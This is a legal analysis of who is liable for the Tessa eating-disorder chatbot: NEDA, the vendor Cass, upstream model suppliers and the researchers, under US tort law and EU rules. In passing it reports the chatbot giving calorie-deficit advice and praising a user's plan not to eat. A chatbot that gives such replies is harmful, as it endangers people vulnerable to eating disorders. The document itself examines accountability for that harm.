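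Google denied all this, arguing in court that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google part in the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not make Google liable for its product. After the ruling, a spokesperson said that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The case then settled before either side had to prove its version, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings that announced the settlement.

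The cloud services are the weakest part of Conway's reasoning. Under the official comments on section 5, technical services do not amount to substantial participation by themselves. Conway herself cited a case in which a manufacturer had designed car seats jointly with Saturn, and the court still did not consider it a substantial participant in integrating them into the cars. Renting out chips seems to involve even less participation in an app's design. The chips may have been indispensable, but that does not distinguish them from the electricity the app needed. Google's position was different because it had allegedly supplied the model as well, so the cloud services could be evidence that it helped put its own model into the app.

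Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* nevertheless treats the ruling as a warning to cloud and hardware providers in general. This goes too far on the component claim, because most such companies don't help develop their customers' models. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, which could in principle apply to a company that provides only cloud services. But that claim requires both actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Conway inferred knowledge from reports that Google's own staff had written about the dangers of LaMDA, and she found that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies. A provider that sells standard computing power to thousands of customers would rarely meet either condition.

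Companies that supply general models have more reason to worry. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman suggests that the ruling could make any company that offers a model for others to build on strictly liable for any resulting harm. Developers might then stop letting outsiders use their models. Under Section 5, however, a developer that sells access to a finished model and takes no part in designing the customer's product is liable only if the model itself is defective.

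That condition could still cover many cases. A tendency to flatter users or to claim to be human carries over into every product built on the model, whereas advice about calorie deficits is dangerous mainly to particular people. A developer that adapts its model for one customer, or helps to choose the filters, comes much closer to substantial participation. The reason for protecting parts suppliers is also weaker here than in the Tennessee case. Komatsu could not watch what Sharp did with its presses once they were installed, but a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every request and could find out fairly easily that one of its customers serves people at risk of anorexia.

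### The European rules, step by step

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* defines "manufacturer" broadly. Article 4(10) includes anyone who develops or produces a product, even for their own use. It also includes anyone who has a product designed or manufactured, and anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on the product. Cass fits the first description. NEDA might fit the second, because it funded the work that led to Tessa, and it might fit the third if the chatbot carried its name.

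A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Both require a commercial activity, but supplying a product for free can be commercial. In the preamble, the European Union gives the example of products supplied in a sponsoring campaign, so Cass could not rely on this defence merely because it provided Tessa to NEDA without payment.

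Article 8 makes the manufacturer of the whole product liable for defective components that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. The component's maker is also liable if the component's defect made the whole product defective. The article is stricter for the integrator than for the supplier because it has no equivalent of the American rule about sound parts. A supplier of a sound part can be liable only if it did enough to count as a developer of the finished product.

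Components include "related services", meaning digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A language model that Cass accessed over the internet would qualify, since Tessa could not have composed answers without it. Cloud computing might also qualify. But chips that ran the program correctly were not defective, so a provider in Google's position would face less risk of liability in Europe for its cloud services than for any model it supplied.

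Article 11(1)(f) gives the component's maker a defence if it can prove that the defect is attributable to the design of the whole product, or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. An upstream developer could say that its model worked as a general model should, and that Cass chose to connect it to a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders without blocking the subject of weight. That would be a strong defence if the developer had not known what Cass was building. (Had Cass used a free, open-source model from a non-commercial developer, the developer would be exempt and Cass would answer for the model alone.)

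Manufacturers used to escape liability if they showed that a defect had probably appeared after they put the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update, a related service, a substantial modification, or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that the cause was within the manufacturer's control. The directive creates no general duty to issue updates. But if a vendor learns that its chatbot is giving dangerous answers and leaves it running, a court could treat the failure to correct it as part of the defect.

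Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has "control" if it makes a change itself, or authorises or consents to someone else making it. It also has control if it can supply updates, directly or through a third party. According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands, or not prohibiting an addition. But if a company advertises a television as including a video app, it remains liable for defects in that app even when the buyer has to download it from another firm.

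Someone who makes a substantial modification to a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer under Article 8(2). Article 4(18) leaves the meaning of "substantial" to product safety law where that law sets a threshold. For high-risk AI systems, the European Union's *Recital 128* (2024), from the preamble to its AI Act, gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that can create a new system. Changes that result from the system's learning after launch do not count if the provider planned and assessed them in advance.

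Where safety law sets no threshold, the modification must meet two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Moving from prewritten replies to generated ones would probably meet both, because it gave Tessa a new capability and exposed users to a new danger from advice that nobody had reviewed. The modifier can still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect.

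These rules also affect whether the new directive covers an older product. The preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one, which reaches the market when the update takes effect. A chatbot launched in 2024 could therefore come under the new directive if its vendor adds a generative model in 2027.

### Tessa with and without NEDA's agreement

In the example of the user who relapses in Austria, suppose that NEDA is an Austrian charity, Cass is still in San Francisco, and Cass added the generated answers after the launch.

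If NEDA agreed to the upgrade, the user could sue Cass as the developer that made it. She could also sue NEDA if it counts as a manufacturer because it commissioned or branded Tessa. NEDA's consent would bring the new feature within its control, so it could not defend itself by showing that the version it launched was safe. Consent would not make NEDA a manufacturer, however.

Cass might answer that Tessa was NEDA's product and that Cass had supplied only a component. Cass would then need to show that the defect came from the product's design or from NEDA's instructions. If NEDA merely approved a feature that Cass proposed, that would not count as an instruction to build it. The defence would be much stronger if NEDA had asked for a chatbot that answered any question and had told Cass how it should respond, but nothing in the public record suggests that NEDA did so.

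If NEDA never knew of the upgrade, Cass's position would barely change. Cass's liability does not depend on whether it told anyone, and it could no longer blame NEDA's instructions. Even if NEDA had been Tessa's only manufacturer at launch, Cass would have become a manufacturer by substantially modifying Tessa.

NEDA's position would improve, because it could now argue that someone else introduced the defect without its consent. The contract could undermine that argument. If it gave Cass a general right to improve Tessa, as Rauws's account would allow, NEDA may have authorised the upgrade without knowing about it. The argument could also fail under the rule that a manufacturer keeps control if it can supply updates through a third party. When NEDA passed on the snack complaint in October 2022, the wording soon disappeared, and the user could say this proves NEDA could change Tessa through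 Cass. This seems to stretch the rule, since being able to ask a vendor for a fix is different from being able to supply one. The preamble also ties liability for later software to software that the manufacturer supplied, authorised or consented to. A charity that was not told about the change, and whose contract did not permit it, should have a good defence as a manufacturer.

An Austrian charity that brought in an American chatbot might still be liable as an importer. When the manufacturer is outside the European Union, the injured person can also sue whoever placed the product on the European market, even if that importer had no say in the design. NEDA's ignorance of the upgrade would not help much either, because the defence for later defects fails if the update was within the manufacturer's control, and Cass controlled it.

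NEDA could reply that Cass had supplied Tessa to Austrian users directly from its own servers, which would make NEDA at most a distributor. But the user could then ask NEDA to identify a manufacturer, importer or authorised representative established in the Union. If none existed, NEDA itself would be liable after a month. A European charity in this position would have good reason to insist, before launch, that its American vendor appoint a representative in the Union.

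NEDA's knowledge matters less to a strict liability claim in the United States. If NEDA distributed Tessa as its own, it would be liable as a manufacturer whether or not it had agreed to the upgrade, because visitors relied on its name either way. Section 402A requires a product to reach the user without substantial change after it leaves the seller, but NEDA would struggle to argue that the upgrade came after that point, because the upgraded Tessa reached people through NEDA's own website.

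The upstream developer's position is the same in both versions because it depends on the model and on the developer's dealings with Cass. The researchers' position is also the same in both. A court might treat their scripted course as a component, but the calorie advice came from a feature that Cass added, and NEDA's agreement to that feature would not make it the researchers' work.

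## What does a nonprofit owe the people to whom it offers the system?

Even if a court found that NEDA was not a maker of Tessa, a user who relapsed could still sue the charity for negligence, because that claim depends on the charity's own conduct. The user would first have to show that a charity offering free help owed them a duty of care.

### Why a volunteer has to be careful

American law does not usually require anyone to help a stranger, and NEDA was free not to offer a chatbot. But someone who starts to help can owe a duty to do it carefully. The Kansas Supreme Court's *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream & Dairy Stores* quotes the rule from section 323 of the Restatement (Second). It applies to anyone who provides a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person. The provider is liable for physical harm caused by their carelessness if that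 carelessness increased the risk of the harm, or if the person was harmed because she relied on the service.

The rule requires more than a plan or a stated intention. In the Kansas case, staff at an ice cream shop sent customers out during a tornado warning, and the tornado threw a truck into two women's car. The shop had an emergency plan for sheltering customers, but the court held that the plan was not an undertaking to protect them when nobody at the shop had seen a tornado or heard a siren. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), the Illinois Supreme Court held that parents who forbade alcohol at their son's party but did nothing to enforce the ban had not undertaken to protect the guests.

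NEDA went further, since it offered Tessa to visitors for fifteen months. Its position is closer to International Harvester's in an earlier case that the Kansas court describes. The company approached farmers, tested the oil in their irrigation engines and told them it was "OK". The test result was wrong, the damage to the engines came to $160,000, and the court upheld a jury's verdict for the farmers.

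A Tessa user could say that she relied on NEDA in the same way. According to Michigan Public, NEDA promoted Tessa as "a meaningful prevention resource", and Thompson described it in an email to helpline volunteers as "a moderated, fully automated resource". The word "moderated" suggests that NEDA believed, or wanted its volunteers to believe, that somebody was checking what Tessa wrote, though the email could hardly have influenced users, who did not receive it.

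The plan to close the helpline might also count against NEDA. The Kansas court quotes a leading textbook's observation that volunteers who are held liable have usually made matters worse, for example by adding to the danger or depriving the person of other help. NEDA was entitled to stop running a helpline, but a caller sent to Tessa instead of a human could argue that NEDA had left her worse off. This argument would matter more against a charity that completed such a replacement, since Tessa went offline just before the transition was due.

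Section 324A extends the same duty to people outside the arrangement. It covers someone who provides a service to one party that is necessary for the protection of another, as Cass did when it ran Tessa for NEDA. In *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, the Kansas Court of Appeals quotes two grounds for liability, that the carelessness increased the risk or that the defendant had taken over a duty the first party owed to the victim. *Beury v. Hicks* concerns a third ground, reliance by the first party or the victim. In that case, a tree-trimming crew told a woman not to worry about a tree because they would check it the following summer if it had no leaves. If Cass assured NEDA that it had dealt with the snack advice, and NEDA stopped looking for problems as a result, an injured user could use NEDA's reliance to support a claim against Cass. That reliance would not automatically excuse NEDA, which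 owed the user a duty of its own.

### What NEDA should have checked

Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green point out that courts often take the standard of care for a service from the relevant profession. Charities that offer chatbots have no settled standard, so a court would have to weigh the burden of each precaution against the likelihood and severity of the harm. Eating disorders can kill, so even a small chance that Tessa would recommend dieting justified a fair amount of checking.

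The launch does not seem careless, because specialists had written the course and tested it in a clinical trial. The important precaution at that stage was to control later changes. A sensible contract would have required Cass to announce any change to Tessa's replies, test it, and wait for NEDA's approval. If the unpublished contract included these terms, NEDA's defence is much stronger.

NEDA's conduct after October 2022 is easier to criticise. Passing on Ostroff's screenshots was the right first step, but removing the reply did not explain how it got there. NEDA could have asked Fitzsimmons-Craft, whose work it had funded and who says her team did not write the reply. If it had asked, it would have known, seven months before Maxwell's conversation, that Tessa was giving users text that its own experts had never approved.

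From then on, reasonable care probably included regular testing. Someone who understood eating disorders could have asked Tessa a fixed list of likely questions, such as how to lose weight or what to eat between meals, and compared the answers with NEDA's guidelines. The tester should have repeated the questions after every known update and also every few weeks, since Cass might change the software without notice. A generative model can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester would also need to ask each question several times, in different words.

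Reading a random sample of messages would have been a weaker check than asking directly, which took Maxwell only one conversation. If one message in a thousand was harmful, as Cass's count for the holiday weekend suggests, someone who read 100 random messages would have had only about a 10% chance of finding a harmful one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 3,000.

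If Rauws is right that NEDA reported a bad generated answer in early 2023, the charity had two warnings before it announced that Tessa would take over from the helpline. Failing to test Tessa by then would be very hard to defend. If NEDA had only the October warning, the need for testing is easier to see in hindsight, but a jury could still reasonably find a breach.

The user would then have to show that testing would have prevented her injury. It probably would have, if she used Tessa after the upgrade and NEDA had time to act on the results. The fault was easy to reproduce, and NEDA took Tessa down within a day of seeing Maxwell's screenshots. It would be harder to show that the advice caused her relapse. NEDA could argue that she would have relapsed anyway, and she could not use the European directive's presumptions in an American negligence claim. But NEDA could not defend itself by saying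 that a healthier person would have ignored the advice, because negligence law generally holds defendants liable for the harm they cause even when the victim was unusually vulnerable.

### Whether being a charity helps

In the early twentieth century, many American courts would have dismissed this claim because NEDA was a charity. USLAW Magazine's *The Charitable Immunity Doctrine in the United States* (2025) traces this immunity to a British case of the 1840s about Heriot's Hospital. Courts reasoned that a charity held its donors' money in trust for its beneficiaries, and that people who accepted free help also accepted the risk of injury. Those arguments became less convincing as charities grew larger and could insure themselves. California, New York, Illinois and Washington have abolished the immunity, and according to the law firm Wagenmaker Law, no state still grants it absolutely.

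The remaining limits on charities' liability could still determine how much a user recovers. Massachusetts generally caps damages against charities at $20,000, which might not pay for a short hospital stay. The Massachusetts Legislature's bill *An Act removing the charitable immunity cap* (2025) was still before a Senate committee in July 2026. Texas allows up to $500,000 per person. In Maryland, a charity with insurance loses its immunity up to its policy limit.

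New Jersey blocks many claims by a charity's own beneficiaries, and someone using Tessa for help would probably count as a beneficiary. The state treats some healthcare charities differently. Its Supreme Court refused full immunity to a community health centre but limited the damages to $250,000, according to the law firm Greenbaum Law. A chatbot on a national website reaches people in all these states, so the parties could first dispute which state's law applies.

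The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, in the US Code's *Title 42, Chapter 139* (2020), protects individual volunteers of nonprofits from liability for harm they cause in that role. Nonprofit Issues' *Federal Law Protects Nonprofit Volunteers* lists exceptions that include gross negligence, recklessness and wilful misconduct. The Act could protect an unpaid member of NEDA's board, but it does not protect NEDA itself. NEDA was worried about its legal exposure from helpline volunteers, and the Act would not have removed that worry, because a charity can be liable for a volunteer's mistake even when the volunteer is not. When NEDA replaced the volunteers with a chatbot, it took on legal exposure from the chatbot instead.

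The European Union's new product liability directive covers only commercial supply, so a supplier's charitable status matters. A free product can still be covered, and recital 26 includes even products made for a publicly funded service. Under recital 14, a nonprofit's supply of free and open-source software should not normally count as business. But that concession requires source code that anyone can use, modify and redistribute, and Tessa ran on a company's proprietary platform.

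A charity with no sales, sponsors or public contract could still argue that its chatbot had no "economic or business character". The argument would be reasonable, because the directive does not say how to treat a nonprofit that gives away proprietary software. Even if the charity won, it could still face claims based on fault under national law, because recital 9 leaves those claims unaffected.

### Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's hiring software

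In a 2024 Canadian case, treating a chatbot as a separate party did not protect its deployer from liability. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded him $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

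Barry Sookman, a lawyer, quotes the tribunal's reasoning in his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline "responsible for all the information on its website", whether a page or a chatbot supplied it. It saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. By the same reasoning, NEDA could not defend Tessa's diet advice by pointing to sound advice elsewhere on its site.

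The decision is a limited precedent for Tessa. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, which based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, whereas NEDA's users bought nothing. That difference probably matters less where someone becomes ill, because courts are generally more willing to impose a duty to avoid physical harm than one to avoid financial loss. Air Canada also told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, and Sookman suggests that evidence of careful training and testing might have helped the airline. NEDA would have such evidence for the original course, but apparently none for the upgraded version.

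*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be liable when it does its customers' work. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor and that the discrimination laws applied to employers.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main federal claims continue. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday. Lin asked what would happen if a vendor knowingly sold software that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this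 to be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

Cass would be in a similar position to that vendor if it added generated answers without telling NEDA. But Lin was interpreting the word "agent" in discrimination statutes, so her ruling does not make Cass NEDA's agent in a negligence claim. Section 324A is a more direct basis for a claim against Cass. The ruling is more useful on delegation, which can add a defendant without releasing the original one. Lin wrote that employers cannot escape liability by handing their traditional functions to a third party. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports similar advice from employment lawyers.

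No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law to continue. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the group bringing the age claim and to refuse wider class actions, arguing that employers made the decisions and that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of those who joined. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

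### Duties under the EU AI Act and state chatbot laws

The European Union's AI Act gives deployers duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a "deployer" uses the system in its work. For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, test the system and document how it works. Article 26 requires the deployer of such a system to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. These duties closely resemble what NEDA should have done after October 2022.

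Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A charity that offered a high-risk chatbot under its own brand could therefore be responsible for testing and paperwork as well as oversight.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The rules may never apply to a chatbot like Tessa. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts CVs as high-risk, so Workday's tools would probably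 qualify, but the Act has no such category for wellbeing chatbots. Tessa would be most likely to count as high-risk as a medical device that needed outside approval, since its purpose was to prevent an illness.

American state laws differ in whom they bind. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, applies to the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in the state, and lets injured users sue. An operator could be a deployer as well as a vendor. But the law covers chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, which does not describe an eight-session course very well. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots binds "suppliers", a consumer-law term that fits a company more easily than a charity that charges nothing. It covers chatbots that use generative AI, so the upgrade could have brought Tessa under it. Illinois forbids any person or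 organisation to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, so NEDA would have had to argue that Tessa provided education, not therapy.

### "We relied on the specialists"

NEDA's best defence is that it knew little about software and left Tessa to people who knew more. Older common law gives this some support. In one case, someone unpaid and untrained tried to refloat a sunken motor launch and tow it to safety. According to the summary on SierraLII, a database of Sierra Leonean law, such a helper owes only the care of an ordinarily prudent person, not that of a professional salvager.

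NEDA could add that it had only undertaken to find competent specialists. The Illinois Supreme Court considered a comparable arrangement, in which a housing authority hired a guard company although it had no duty of its own to protect residents from crime. The court treated this as a voluntary undertaking, but hiring guards is a narrower commitment than doing their work. NEDA's choice looks reasonable, since it picked academics who had run a clinical trial and a company that specialised in mental-health chatbots. But NEDA also recommended Tessa on its own website, decided who should use it, and handled complaints about its responses.

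The defence is convincing on the technical questions. NEDA could not be expected to inspect Cass's code or know how a generative model works, and if Cass concealed the upgrade, NEDA had no reason to look for one before the first complaint. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general problem in AI supply chains, where the organisation using a system understands that use best but may not know about weaknesses its suppliers have found. They propose that regulators divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

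On that approach, NEDA's lack of technical knowledge does not excuse its failure to check the replies. Recognising that a calorie deficit is bad advice for someone at risk of anorexia requires knowledge of eating disorders, which NEDA had and Cass may not have had. Thompson herself said the content was against NEDA's policy. NEDA did not need access to the software to find it, because anyone could type a question into the public website.

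NEDA's reliance on specialists therefore protects it fairly well for the launch and first months, but much less after October 2022. A smaller charity with no clinical staff might say it could not judge the replies at all. A court would then ask why it had offered the chatbot to vulnerable people without finding someone who could.

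## When do researchers answer for a system they designed but do not run?

NEDA had reason to trust Tessa's designers because they had tested the chatbot on real users and published the results. Their studies show which weaknesses the designers knew about before the launch, so a user who tried to hold them responsible would start with those studies.

### What the trial and the transcripts showed

Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot Tessa or join a waiting list, and followed them for six months. Concern about weight and shape fell more among the women who used Tessa, by about a fifth of a standard deviation at three and six months (d = −0.20 and −0.19), which researchers conventionally call a small effect. Their eating disorder symptoms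 also fell further at three months (d = −0.29), but not at six. Tessa had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, or how far the women accepted thinness as an ideal, which was one of the main risk factors the team hoped to change.

In the most encouraging result, the odds of staying below the threshold for a clinical eating disorder were 2.37 times as high in the Tessa group at three months and 2.13 times as high at six. These estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval at six months is 1.26 to 3.59), and the researchers concluded only that Tessa may prevent some cases.

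The trial supported offering the scripted course but provided less evidence about its safety. Because the trial compared the course with a waiting list, it could not separate the effect of the course from the effect of receiving any attention. Sharp and colleagues suggest comparing such chatbots with one that gives advice on another subject. A trial of this size can also miss rare harms. If 350 women used Tessa and none suffered a particular injury, the true rate could still be nearly 1% (the usual approximation for the upper limit, at 95% confidence, is 3 ÷ 350).

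Chan and colleagues looked directly for bad replies from Tessa. They collected 52,129 comments from 2,409 users between September 2019 and May 2020, and from December seven members of the team read the transcripts every month. Some exchanges were alarming. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa suggested a pat on the back for the hard work. Another user recalled feeling best about their body when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that they could remember feeling confident.

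The team replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording. After 10 March 2020 the reviewers read another 26,305 lines of comments and found only a few minor errors, though they had no scoring guide and did not measure how often they agreed. They also acknowledged that the new reply to "Don't eat", which thanked the user for thinking about the question, still did not address the plan to stop eating.

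Fitzsimmons-Craft later told Michigan Public that Tessa "couldn't go off the rails" by design. The design did limit what Tessa could write, but her team had seen it send an otherwise harmless sentence that was harmful to the person who received it.

None of this evidence covers the version that Maxwell used. A reviewer can read every reply a scripted chatbot can send, but that became impossible once Cass added generated answers, which the trial had not tested. Even small changes can cause faults. For example, users could no longer unsubscribe after the team added a reminder message in January 2020. The audience had also changed, since the researchers' screening survey excluded women who already appeared to have an eating disorder, whereas anyone could open a chatbot on a public website.

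### Dangers in the original design

A designer is most clearly responsible for a danger that was already in the design. In *Garcia*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied a rule that people who create a foreseeable risk to others owe a duty of care if they are in a position to control that risk. The Tessa researchers met both conditions during their study because they wrote the replies, could change them, and knew that some users wrote about starving themselves.

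Suppose a user had written "Don't eat" after the revision, Tessa had replied with thanks, and the user had become seriously ill. She could argue that the researchers knew about this weakness and had a remedy available, because the vendor's platform already recognised some keywords and could interrupt the course when one appeared. A similar trigger for talk of not eating might have directed her to help. The researchers could answer that keyword triggers misfire. When one user wrote about "hurting myself" with negative conversations, the crisis module asked about suicide and then looped until the user gave up and never came back. A court could reasonably side with either party, but the dispute would be about the researchers' own work.

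The calorie advice is different. The researchers did foresee that somebody might build a less scripted Tessa, since Chan and colleagues proposed training an AI-driven version on conversations from large numbers of users if the chatbot proved effective. But foreseeing a possible successor is very different from foreseeing that the vendor would add generated answers to a live service, apparently without telling the deployer. The original design did not make dieting advice more likely, because it turned away questions outside the script, and by 2023 the researchers had no control over the software.

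### The handover

A user might argue instead that the researchers were careless when they handed over Tessa. They knew it needed continued attention. In January 2022, a month before NEDA's launch, Chan and colleagues advised teams to keep reviewing transcripts even after a program is final, because later changes can introduce new problems. They also wrote that content developers and technology companies need clear expectations of each other.

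Reading the transcripts took the team at most 60 hours over six months, not counting meetings and repairs. Continuing to review them for at most ten hours a month would have been a small commitment for a service aimed at people at risk of a deadly illness, and the researchers were well placed to tell NEDA so.

A careful handover agreement would have identified the version tested in the trial, listed its known weaknesses, and specified who would read the transcripts. It would also have required Cass to notify the researchers before changing how Tessa composed its replies. It could have given the researchers the right to review such changes, or at least to withdraw their names. The course came from an older copyrighted programme, so the copyright holder could have made these terms a condition of using it. Nothing published shows whether the researchers asked for any of them.

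American courts would probably hesitate to find researchers negligent for not bargaining for control over someone else's business. The duty to warn is better established. Under section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, people who supply something they know to be dangerous must take reasonable care to inform its users, unless they have reason to think the users will notice the danger. A court would first have to extend this rule from physical objects to software. The researchers could then point out that they had published Tessa's failures in plain language, with examples, before the launch.

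The user would also have to show that better terms would have prevented her injury. If Cass failed to tell NEDA, its own client, about the upgrade, it might also have ignored a promise to notify the researchers. A clause requiring NEDA to pass complaints to the designers could have helped more, because it would have covered the snack advice of October 2022. So the researchers may deserve some blame if they left without arranging any oversight, but it would be hard to establish that they were liable for the calorie advice.

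### Lending a name

People who did not make a product can still be liable for vouching for it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals case, a woman sued Hearst, the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, after slipping on a vinyl floor in new shoes. Hearst had let the shoemaker use the magazine's seal, which assured readers that Hearst had satisfied itself that such products were good. The woman alleged that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

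The court let her sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation but not under strict liability. It reasoned that an endorser that has not claimed to examine every item should not be liable for one pair with a manufacturing defect, but could be liable for a general design it claimed to have checked.

On this reasoning, the Tessa researchers could be liable if they had made careless claims about the scripted course, but they published modest claims and disclosed embarrassing failures. They said nothing about the upgraded version. The court also gave weight to Hearst's profit from the advertising that came with its seal, whereas academics usually gain only funding and reputation.

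Their position would be weaker if they had learned of the upgrade and let NEDA keep using the trial to recommend Tessa. Their reputation clearly had value to NEDA. Thompson defended the charity in 2023 by telling Michigan Public that the harmful content "would never have been scripted" by Fitzsimmons-Craft and C. Barr Taylor, another designer, and she called both experts.

Researchers or their university could be strictly liable under the European Union's directive if their name is on the product itself, as NEDA could. A university crest on the chatbot's opening screen might be enough, but being listed as an author of a journal article would not.

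### Silence after learning of a problem

Researchers' strongest duties are to the people they study. *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001) arose from research in Baltimore that compared cheaper ways of reducing lead-paint hazards in rented homes. The institute measured lead in the homes' dust and in the blood of the children living there. It did not tell one mother about high dust readings until about nine months after taking the samples, and by then her daughter's blood also contained too much lead.

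The trial courts had ruled that the institute owed the families no duty. Maryland's highest court disagreed, holding that a consent form can create a contract and that a duty of care can arise from the relationship between researcher and subject or from the federal rules on research. It sent the cases back for trial.

By the same reasoning, the Tessa team probably owed something to the user who wrote "Don't eat" during the study. Reviews were monthly, so weeks could pass before anyone read such a message. Chan and colleagues describe rewriting the reply but do not mention contacting the user, and they could not have contacted those who used Tessa anonymously. They report a screening survey for only 210 of the 2,409 users, so some of the others may already have been ill.

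A visitor to NEDA's website in 2023 had signed no consent form and was not taking part in the trial, so she could not have relied on *Grimes*. Ethics-board review would not have protected her either. A board at Palo Alto University had approved Chan and colleagues' procedures. Under the federal rules for human research, investigators must normally get a board's approval before changing an approved study, so adding generated answers during the trial would have required a new review. That requirement no longer applies once a study becomes a public service that nobody is studying. Under the same rules, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. Regulators had effects on public policy in mind, but the wording could also cover what a charity later does with a successful chatbot.

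Some designers keep studying their system after its release. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* surveys the first six months of public use of a rule-based chatbot that researchers built. Designers who do this are more likely to discover a problem, but they also take on duties to the users who take part. The law therefore gives researchers an unfortunate incentive to end their involvement when the trial ends.

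Former designers might still have to act on what they learn. Under section 321 of the Restatement (Second), people who realise that something they did has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm, even if the act seemed safe at the time. In states that follow the section, this duty would cover a fault in the researchers' own scripts. It fits the calorie advice poorly, because Cass created that risk. There is also no sign that NEDA or Cass told the researchers about the October complaint or the upgrade, so they may not have known there was anything to warn about.

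If the researchers had known about the danger, the moral case against their silence would be much stronger than the legal one. Few people would have understood the danger as well as they did, and a single email to NEDA might have been enough. Sharp and colleagues argue that the teams behind such chatbots should disclose flaws as openly as researchers report a failed trial.

### Exemptions for research and open-source software

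The European Union's product liability directive has no general exemption for research. Article 2(2) excludes only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to recital 14, this exclusion is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research. Under recital 13, mere source code counts as information rather than a product. A university team that posts its chatbot's code online for anyone to use would therefore normally not be liable under the directive.

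Under recital 15, only a company that builds the code into a commercial product is liable for the code's defects. If the Tessa researchers had released their scripts this way in Austria and Cass had built them into a paid service, a user harmed by the reply to "Don't eat" could have claimed against Cass under the directive, even though Cass had not written the reply. The user could still have sued the researchers for negligence under national law.

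A university can easily lose the exemption by engaging in a commercial activity. Charging a licence fee probably counts. So does supplying software in exchange for personal data, unless the university uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Read literally, that could cover a team that offers a free chatbot on condition that it may study the conversations, even if the team earns nothing from them.

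The exemption also conflicts with a careful handover. A licence that prohibited adding a generative model, or required the designers' approval first, would not qualify as open source. Researchers can still avoid the directive if they supply nothing commercially, but those who rely on the open-source exemption must give up the control that would best protect vulnerable users.

The EU AI Act has broader exemptions, but they concern regulatory duties, not compensation. It does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a system reaches the market. The second exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions. A trial like Tessa's might not fit either exemption neatly, because it involved members of the public and the team hoped to release the chatbot afterwards.

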